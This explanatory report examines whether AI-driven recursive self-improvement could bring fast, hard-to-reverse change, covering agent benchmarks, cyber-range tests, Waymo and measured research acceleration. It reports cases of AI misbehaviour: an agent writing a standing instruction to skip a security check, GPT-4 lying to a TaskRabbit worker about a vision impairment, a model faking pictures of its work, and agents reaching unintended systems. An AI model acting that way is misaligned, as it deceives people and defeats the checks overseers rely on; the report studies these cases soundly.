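# Could AI that acts in the world and improves itself bring fast, hard-to-reverse technological change, and what could limit it?

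## What is the worry, and what do its terms mean?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. For most of the field's history, people did all the work of building AI systems. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now hand a growing share of that work to AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a browser, a code terminal or a robot. For example, a chatbot asked about trains to Leeds lists them, while an agent compares the fares, buys a ticket and adds the departure to the user's calendar.

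The worry is that an AI able to act on its own, help design its successor and direct machines could change the world faster than people can judge the change or stop it. Suppose a company's agents write the code for its next model, run the training experiments and select the results worth keeping, and the next model then does all this faster. After a few rounds, the staff might be approving changes they cannot follow, while the newest model also runs a drug laboratory and schedules the machines in a chip factory.

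In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the automation of AI research for researchers, officials and forecasters. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports two concerns from the workshop: people understand and check less of the research as AI does more of it, and they have less time to notice and respond to problems as the research speeds up. Both weaken oversight, which is people's practical ability to understand, approve, correct and stop what an AI system does. A manager who signs a thousand-page contract after five minutes has the authority to approve it but exercises no oversight in this sense, because five minutes is too short to understand it.

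### A chain of six claims

Any of these claims could turn out false while the ones before it hold.

1. AI can act. Agents finish long tasks in the real world without a person checking each step.
2. AI speeds up AI research. Better models arrive sooner, which is a stronger claim than that programmers produce more code.
3. The speed-up feeds on itself. Each better model shortens the wait for the next, even though researchers find the easy ideas first and chips are scarce.
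4. The acceleration spreads to the physical world, where an experiment takes as long as cells take to grow.
5. The results are hard to reverse: people could undo them only at a cost, or after a delay, that makes undoing unlikely. A city that grew up around the car could tear out its motorways, but few cities do.
6. Safeguards come too late. Companies and governments learn what they should have stopped once they can no longer stop it.

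Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step in such a chain needs its own evidence, because proof of serious harm or excellent test performance is not proof of a whole path to catastrophe. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made a similar point in September 2026, arguing that handing tasks to AI is not the same as automating them, and that neither amounts to automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement or an explosion. As a precedent, he pointed to software teams, many of which now let AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and ship products only moderately faster.

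A conclusion that depends on a long chain of claims can be much less likely than any one of them. If six independent claims each had an 80% chance of being true, all six would be true only about 26% of the time. But the claims here are not independent. An AI that had advanced rapidly in software would probably also be better at designing robots and harder to oversee, so a runaway at the third step would make each later step more likely.

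Sienicki and Sienicki offer a formula for the last claim, the capability-control gap: G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t). C_AI(t) is what AI systems can consequentially do at time t, and C_control(t) is the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical systems to understand, monitor and interrupt them. If capability grows faster than control, the gap widens. A widening gap alone does not prove danger, since the safeguards may still have margin to spare, and a steady gap may already be unsafe. The formula helps organise questions but cannot produce a forecast, because nobody has a scale for measuring either quantity.

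### Good's machine and the modern loop

The classic argument comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one. Good argued that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave people far behind.

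Good thought human survival depended on building the machine early. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote him often leave out that condition, but an essay by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, which The Decoder carries, includes it. In the same passage, Good judged it more probable than not that the machine would arrive within the twentieth century.

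His argument starts with a machine that already beats everyone at everything, but the modern version starts with a much less capable one. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a first AI that helps create a second, which helps create a third. It calls this "recursive self-improvement" even if people still do almost all of the work or the gains soon fizzle out. The term applies whether a system edits its own files or builds an entirely new system.

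The loop can also run across many separate systems. In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, Eric Drexler pointed out that AI research consists of tasks, and that AI can automate tasks. The technology can therefore improve recursively without any single opaque system rewriting itself. In practice, the improving system is a company, including its staff, AI agents, computers and record of past experiments.

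The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* describes an "easy" kind, in which AI systems replace human researchers and develop other, better AI, and a "hard" kind, in which an AI rebuilds itself on a different design but keeps the same memories and goals. Much confusion comes from treating doubts about the hard kind as doubts about the easy kind.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter technical definition that falls between these uses. Under this definition, a system improves itself recursively when it revises the mechanism that governs its later updates and then uses the revised mechanism, even if a person approves each change. A student who learns more French is improving, but one who finds a better way to study, and studies that way while looking for an even better one, is doing something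 closer to recursion.

Pu and colleagues also describe a small experiment by Roesner and Kohno that illustrates one of the dangers. One agent could edit both its own procedure for making improvements and a second agent that did programming tasks. The experimenters planted tasks that a standard security check would have blocked, and the first agent responded by writing a standing instruction to skip the check. Later versions inherited that instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean test set.

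Forethought worries about the same thing at full scale, where one AI with bad aims could deliberately corrupt every AI that came after it. It also warns that bigger jumps between models would deny society the chance to learn from the mistakes of intermediate ones, and that a lead of a few months over a rival could become decisive. Work on alignment, the effort to make AI follow human intentions and values, might also fall behind. Fortune (2026) attributes this fear to many safety specialists.

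### Three degrees of self-improvement

At the lowest degree, AI is a research tool for a person who decides what to try and does most of the work. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic's research institute in June 2026, dates this stage at the company to 2023–2025, when staff asked chatbots for short pieces of code and pasted them into their files.

At the middle degree, AI does most of the research, while people choose the goals, judge the results and decide what to release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced a step towards this, an automated "research intern" that carries out clearly specified jobs people give it, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

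Full recursive self-improvement needs no person in the loop. In TechRadar's *'You would be able to say to it*, one of Anthropic's co-founders describes it as telling an AI to make a better version of itself, which the AI then does. Anthropic expects that the pace of progress would then depend on the supply of computing power and on how quickly the AI found more efficient methods, while people would mostly check and validate the work. The company says it is unsure what would happen to alignment. The models might solve problems that people have failed to solve, or today's rare misbehaviour might compound from one generation of models to the next until nobody understood it.

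Frontier developers currently stand somewhere between the lowest degree and the middle one. In October 2025 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, whom Deni Ellis Béchard quoted in *Scientific American*, described the stage as "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy". By June 2026 Anthropic judged that its models could match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but still lagged well behind them in choosing what to aim for. (How much faster all this makes the research is a separate matter of measurement.)

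The step from the middle degree to the full one matters most for control. Narayanan argues that people need not supervise every task as long as they can step in at enough points in the overall process, and he sees full self-improvement as the point where that balance could fail. OpenAI has said that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely, and that its reasons for building automated researchers do not necessarily justify pursuing rapid self-improvement.

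### The dispute over the word "self"

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (November 2026), Eryk Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. A swarm of agents today is many copies of one trained model. He argues that a swarm fed only its own output behaves like a microphone next to its loudspeaker, which produces a howl. To improve, a system needs varied input and a signal that distinguishes better results from worse ones. That signal is easy to get in code and mathematics, because a program passes its tests or fails them, and developers have trained models intensively on such tasks. In his view, gains on these tasks do not show that a model can direct a research programme.

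His main evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents questions taken from unpublished conference papers, hid the papers from them, and asked the original authors to grade the results. The agents managed the engineering, but they chose hypotheses poorly and kept pursuing approaches that had clearly failed.

The objection is strongest against a system that improves itself without any outside information. Frontier developers do not work that way. They constantly receive new data, customers' complaints and researchers' hunches, and every training run produces a measurement that the model did not make up. It is harder to replace the people who decide which questions are worth a run. On that point, the agents' failure is evidence against full self-improvement with the models of that time, but it is unclear whether it is evidence against later models. Anthropic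 suspects that "research taste" may be another ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires.

### Names for the quantities in dispute

A software feedback loop is the part of recursive self-improvement that comes from better algorithms and training methods, with a fixed stock of chips. It is like a bakery that keeps the same ovens but finds better recipes, each of which helps it find the next. In an industrial feedback loop, automated factories and robots produce more factories and robots, so physical output grows without more human labour, as if the bakery's machines built more baking machines.

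Experiment compute is the computing power that researchers use to test ideas, as distinct from the labour of coming up with the ideas and coding them. However many researchers there are, they can run only as many experiments as their computing power allows.

Effective compute, a common measure of overall AI progress, is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Twice the computing power with algorithms three times as efficient gives six times the effective compute. Doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double. For example, savings that earn 7% interest a year double in about ten years.

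Returns to research, written r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling the effort makes the software four times as efficient. If r is one half, doubling the effort produces only half a doubling, making the software about 1.4 times as efficient. Much of the case for or against a self-feeding software loop depends on whether r is above or below 1.

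A waiting period is a required delay between finishing a new model and using it to build more capable ones, like keeping lorries off a new bridge until load tests are done.

### Two readings of the same tools, and three camps

Toner and colleagues describe observers who watch the same AI tools at work and disagree about what they are seeing. Some see the start of Good's feedback loop, while others see a change as mundane as the move from paper to digital spreadsheets. New data may not settle the disagreement, because each side can explain it in its own terms. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, a person who expected slow progress could call that a sign of limited general intelligence, while a person who expected fast progress could blame immature software around the model. A rising share of automated tasks is also ambiguous, since those tasks may be the easiest to specify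 and check. Even so, the workshop's participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that it deserves preparation now.

Three broad camps have formed around the question.

The first expects runaway acceleration. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano goes further and thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.

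The second camp expects bottlenecks and slow adoption. Its usual argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that do not speed up limit how fast the whole can go. If AI made 80% of research work ten times faster and left the rest alone, research would go about 3.6 times faster. Even if that 80% took no time, research would go only five times faster. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that self-improvement is real but denies that it leads to a fast takeoff. Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor also expect delays outside the laboratory. In their view, as explained in Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, inventing a technology, turning it into a useful product and getting society to adopt it are separate steps, and most recent AI advances belong to the first.

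These two camps can be closer than they sound. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation published in late November (Patel, 2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, gave about 20%.

The third camp fears a gradual but lasting loss of human influence, and its case does not depend on who wins that argument. In Sienicki and Sienicki's account, institutions could hand over one consequential decision after another and come to depend on the arrangement, without any disaster and perhaps while prosperity grows. The loss becomes permanent when people no longer have a realistic way to take the decisions back. Delegation alone does not cause this, since people may keep the right to decide and the means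 to replace the system.

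## What can AI systems already do in the world on their own?

A language model by itself takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a file or send an email. To turn it into an agent, a developer connects it to an ordinary program, called a scaffold, that treats some of the model's output as commands and carries them out.

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent why her website shows the wrong price for a kettle. The scaffold passes the model her request and a list of tools, each with a short description. The model replies with a command, perhaps to search the site's code for "kettle". The scaffold runs the search and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then picks its next step, such as changing a line of code, and loads the page to see whether the price is right. This cycle of choosing an action, calling a tool and reading the result repeats until the model reports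 that it has finished or the agent runs out of time or money.

The model does not have to be right the first time, because if its change breaks the page, it gets the error message and can try something else. This helps most where failures are easy to detect, and less with problems such as an ugly logo, which produces no error message.

What an agent can do depends on its tools. With web access, it can look up today's prices and fill in forms, which lets it use almost any service that has a website. If it can run code, it can process ten thousand files as easily as one and write new tools for itself. With a payment card, it can rent servers or order parts. It can also hire people to do much of what remains, such as signing for a parcel or photographing a building. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described an early case in 2023. During a safety test, the model got a worker on the errand site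 TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out, after telling him that it had a vision impairment. A researcher had to carry out the model's browser commands by hand, but agents now operate browsers themselves.

None of these extensions requires a more capable model, so a developer can give an agent new abilities in an afternoon by connecting another tool. Developers are also letting agents run for longer and direct one another. In September 2026 OpenAI described "dots", always-on agents that run on its model GPT-6 Astra. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that an engineer at the software company Datadog compared Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, to an incident commander that sends faster models to gather information while it coordinates the work.

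### Freelance jobs from start to finish

Most tests of agents use short tasks that a computer can grade. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could finish whole jobs that a client would pay for. The researchers collected 240 projects, most of them real work by freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork, in fields including architecture, game development, animation and data analysis. Each project has a written brief, the necessary files and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few took more than 100 hours or cost over $10,000.

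An agent receives a project's brief and files and submits its work. Three people compare that work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025, the best of six agents, Manus, reached 2.5%, or about six projects. These were mostly cheap projects, since they earned Manus $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%.

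The failures were often crude. Across all the agents, evaluators rated about 46% of the work as poor and 36% as incomplete, and about 18% contained corrupted files. In one typical case, an agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Agents did better at editing sound, designing logos, writing reports and coding interactive charts. Mazeika and colleagues traced many of the failures to agents' inability to check their own work, especially when that meant viewing a building from several angles or playing a game.

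The best score then grew roughly sixteenfold in thirteen months. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026), reported that Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026, nearly twice the score of the next-best model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for the successor model, Fable 5.2, at a high effort setting, compared with about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

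Better models account for only part of that rise. By July the testers had added a second agent to the scaffold to act as a demanding client. It opened the files, took screenshots, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it accepted the result or the money ran out. According to 新智元, each agent had 24 hours and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose maker charges more for its output. The 2.5% and 16.1% figures therefore come from different combinations of model, scaffold and budget. This makes it hard to tell how much one new model added, but it matters less for judging what AI can do on its own, because people who use agents use the whole combination.

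The second agent cannot fix everything, because AI is still a poor judge of such work. In a test that replaced the index's human judges with AI ones, the AI judges overrated GPT-5.5 nearly threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of its 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the model and inspecting its shape.

Even a score of 100% would not mean that AI could do all remote work. The index leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and jobs whose results take months to appear, such as raising a website's position in search results. Each job in the index also comes with everything needed to do it, which few employers provide.

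The research organisation Epoch AI ran a test closer to employment, using tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The agents had to gather the context themselves. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the leading models met about 65% of the marking criteria on average. A month later Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two in the title, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. These results are broadly consistent with the 41.3%, since a freelance brief already defines the task, while much of an employee's work is deciding what the task is. When an agent completes only two-thirds of a task, a colleague also has to work out what is missing.

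Results in programming are similar, although developers have trained models on it more heavily than on almost anything else. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a change to an open-source project is good enough to accept, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, according to Franzen. Letting it work longer did not always help. The most expensive setting cost $44.70 a task and scored lower than the setting below it.

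In programming, agents tend to succeed at short jobs and fail at long ones, but 新智元 reports that this pattern does not hold on the Remote Labor Index. The time a job takes a person is therefore a poor predictor of whether an agent can do it, at least across trades as different as sound editing and architecture.

### A simulated company network

Agents have gone furthest in computer security, where each attempt either succeeds or fails and is easy to repeat. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on simulated company networks that it calls cyber ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these ranges, a small and weakly defended network. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across all ten.

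AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy. Its earlier networks contained a planted weakness for the model to find, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this one had stronger defences and no planted weakness. The agents started with a goal and administrative control of the machines in the fictional company's research department, and received no further help.

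In an AISI cyber test, GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never reached it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The agents formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks. This is among the clearest cases of an AI system pursuing a goal through many steps without help.

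The test conditions favoured the attacker, though. OpenAI's models normally refuse much of this work, and AISI tested them with those safeguards off. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further conditions. Automated protection was running, but no security team, human or AI, was watching for intruders and responding to them. The network was small, had no real users and, unlike most companies' networks, used no cloud services. A configuration mistake also gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended.

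The lack of a security team is probably the most important of these. If an agent works for 15 hours, defenders have 15 hours to notice it, and we can't tell from the test whether they would. All twelve attempts succeeded, but they were all on one network, Zero Energy. This is good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably break into that network, but much weaker evidence that it can break into others.

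Results on real products were more mixed. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested the model on challenges involving real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard, but none in the top category, "elite". GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14% and 17% in each of the first three categories. During tests like these, agents have also reached real systems that nobody meant them to touch.

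### Robots

The agent cycle also works for a robot, with cameras in place of web pages and motors in place of tools. But a motor needs a new command several times a second, and it can't execute a command like "pick up the cup".

Vision-language-action models take in a camera image and an instruction in plain words, and output movements. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, is a simple example. Its developers started with a model trained on pictures and text from the web, then trained it further on recordings of people steering a robot arm through everyday tasks. They wrote each movement as a short string of numbers that specified how far the gripper should move in each direction, how far it should turn and how wide it should open. The model could then predict movements the same way it predicted text. After the robot made each movement, the camera took a new picture and the model predicted the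 next string.

Because of the web training, RT-2 could follow instructions that never appeared in the robot recordings. When told to pick up the extinct animal, it chose a toy dinosaur. But it did not learn new movements from the web data. A model trained on web pages may recognize a folded shirt and still be unable to fold one, so someone has to record the movements to train it.

RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time in situations unlike those in its training, twice the rate of its predecessor. But a robot that succeeded with each object 62% of the time would clear all five objects from a table in only about 9% of attempts. Even at 95% per step, it would complete a twenty-step job only about a third of the time, unless it could notice its mistakes and recover.

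The RT-2 figure is three years old and should not be used to judge the robots of 2026. Demonstrations are a poor substitute, because a video of a robot loading a dishwasher does not show how many attempts came before it, or whether the robot had practised on that dishwasher. Anthropic credits Fable 5.2 and its sister model Mythos 5.2 with "substantial progress on robotics evaluations". That is evidence of improvement, but it does not give a success rate in unfamiliar homes, which would settle how far robots can act on their own. It remains unproven that general-purpose robots already do unfamiliar work reliably.

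### Waymo

Driverless cars have a track record that other robots lack. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, gives more than half a million rides a week with nobody in the driver's seat. A driverless car's job is simpler than a household robot's in one respect, since it has to avoid objects rather than handle them.

In 2025, Waymo's cars had already driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's published analysis found that they were involved in roughly 80% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over the same distance. That difference is unlikely to be luck over so many miles. But American drivers have only about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so we can't yet conclude much about deaths.

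On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a stretch of US Route 101, a California freeway, that was closed for construction, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Others had done the same before, and a widely shared video showed one trying to get past police who were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit to keep its driverless cars off freeways, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety".

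The order covered only California, but Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide, its second freeway halt of the year. Waymo had offered these rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). City rides continued.

The crash record and the ban are consistent. Waymo says that nobody was hurt in the freeway incidents, so they would not appear in a count of injury crashes. A system can be safer per mile than people on average and still make a mistake that few people would make, such as driving into a closed road where crews may be working. Unlike one driver's bad habit, a software flaw is present in every car that runs the same software. Once engineers find a fix, it can also reach the whole fleet.

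### Where people are still needed

Software agents are ahead of robots partly because their failures are easier to undo. AISI could give GPT-6.2 Astra a fresh copy of the network for each of its 12 runs, and a programming agent can reverse a bad change in a second, but a robot can't restore a glass it has broken. Developers can also run a thousand copies of a software agent at once to give it more practice, while a thousand robots cost money, take up room and break. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have designed three working electronic devices from scratch, according to Anthropic, but building a device from a design also requires parts, tools and physical work.

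AI systems do not always do better on a computer than in the physical world. Waymo's cars have a better injury record than human drivers, while the best agents still fail more than half of the tasks in the Remote Labor Index, all of which are done on a computer. In the successful cases, somebody had narrowed the job and could tell whether it had gone well. For the Remote Labor Index, that meant a complete brief, all the necessary files and a list of acceptable formats. For Zero Energy, it meant a network, a starting point and a precise goal. Waymo prepares each city before it opens a service there.

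Physical systems also need people to look after them. Technicians clean, charge and repair Waymo's cars and collect the ones that get stuck. When a car's software cannot interpret a situation, it can request help from a remote worker, who looks through the car's cameras and suggests what to do. The car still controls its own steering and brakes. A fleet that needed one such worker per car would save little labour, so the number of cars each worker can look after is a useful indicator of how independent the cars are.

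Agents also depend on people legally. An agent cannot own a bank account, sign a lease or hold a driving permit, so a person or company must do so for it. California could bar Waymo from its freeways within a week of the Route 101 incident because Waymo needed a permit that the state could change. Most software agents need no permit, only an account in someone's name. This dependence is weaker than a car's need for a mechanic, because a stolen or carelessly lent account works as well as one its owner supervises.

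## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best outside estimate is that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as they did before late 2025. Anthropic reports more than 45 times as much code per engineer as in 2024, yet AI has done badly on some tests of original research. These results can all be true because they measure different parts of the work. Building a better model takes engineering (writing and maintaining the software that trains it), running experiments, and choosing what to try. AI has advanced most in engineering and least in choosing what to try.

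### Writing the code

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80% is if anything too low, because it includes only lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude, and other programs generated some of the rest. By September the share had passed 90%, according to a securities filing that Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026).

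From 2021 to 2024, the amount of code each engineer at Anthropic merged per day barely changed. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much as in 2024, and for the third quarter the filing puts the figure at more than 45 times. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity. The 45-fold figure is an even less reliable measure of that gain. Anthropic's models did not start improving five times faster between spring and autumn, so most of the jump probably reflects how much less effort it now takes to produce a line of code.

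Some of the new code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge guessed that the fixes would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic was very unlikely to have paid someone to do that, so they did not save four years of anyone's time.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimated how much writing eight times the code could raise a researcher's total output. One of its models was Cobb-Douglas, a standard tool in economics that raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. If coding took half her time before AI and still does, her output in this model rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. METR's other models also gave more than 2. All of them assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. For 45 times the code, the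 same formula gives 6.7 times the output, which is a good reason to doubt that assumption.

Anthropic has also surveyed its staff about this. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 people on its research teams was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could with no AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, replied in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, asking what exactly the question was and how long people had spent answering it. METR had similar complaints about an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. METR found the sample too small and the framing poor, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one blank answer as a "no".

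One reason to distrust such answers is that people can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In early 2025, METR timed experienced programmers on real tasks with and without AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (the confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%), yet the programmers believed it had sped them up. The tools were far weaker then, so the 19% figure can't be used to estimate the effect of current tools, but people may be no better now at judging their own speed. METR later tried to repeat the trial but could not get a reliable estimate. It had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time people who had several agents working at once. METR thinks AI probably did speed up programmers by early 2026, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

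### Running the experiments

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

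Anthropic warns against reading the figure of 52 as a real gain in training speed, because the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Specialists have already removed most of the inefficiency from the software that trains a frontier model. Comparing models is more useful, since they all started from the same code. In eleven months, AI went from roughly matching a skilled person on this test to far outdoing one. The test is also close to ideal for an AI system, because it has a clear goal and gives a score after every attempt.

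To measure how Claude performs on real work, Anthropic sorts its staff's coding sessions by difficulty and has another copy of Claude judge whether each one succeeded without corrections. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. In one such case, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little text about the problem, and Claude tested one setting after another until it found the obscure debugging option responsible. This took about two hours instead of the two to three days Anthropic would normally expect. The Claude judge might be lenient towards Claude, but leniency alone would explain the 50-point rise only if it had also grown a great deal.

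When experiments are quicker to code, researchers can test ideas they would otherwise have skipped. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that staff used to leave some ideas untested because each took a day or two to code, but now test many more. The extra experiments still need computing power, however, and may all turn out to be useless.

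### Choosing what to try

In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents designed all the experiments on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

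Anthropic tested research judgement more directly, using 129 moments from real sessions between January and March 2026 when one of its researchers had set off in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

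The rise from 51% to 64% is evidence of improvement, but 64% does not show that the model has better judgement than the staff, because Anthropic picked moments at which it knew the person had gone wrong. The company also ran the test on 127 moments at which the researcher's choice had been strong. The models won only about 20% of the time on those, so in April 2026 a researcher with a good idea was still usually right to keep to it over the model's suggestion.

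In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the 26% depends on how those models distinguish leading a piece of work from helping with it. However, it would be hard to produce such a large rise in six months just by changing that distinction.

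### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

None of this measures how much sooner better models arrive. Anthropic let an outside team from METR study that question from 12 August to 29 October for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not try those models.

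METR's public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are relative to one another, the estimate varied between 1.1 and 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The wider range matters more because 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. Most of the team concluded from the scores and the other evidence that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the old rate. METR added that 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

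When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR could not publish most of what it found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything confidential, and it removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, saying they could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He said AI is speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". The public has to take METR's word that the hidden evidence supports the conclusion. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, several of METR's own people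 had not expected much acceleration, which gave METR some reason to be careful in vouching for the conclusion.

The redactions matter because the company's public statements can lag behind its private ones. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. (In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its own early-warning threshold.)

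### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR's guess is about 80%, which it calls substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI had become the main factor by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagree about AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

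Another possible explanation is that Anthropic was late to a change that had already happened elsewhere. In 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, using reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts). In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer points out that OpenAI's scores on the public index began to rise about twice as fast at that time, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a similar amount. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough, so there is less reason to credit them with Anthropic's.

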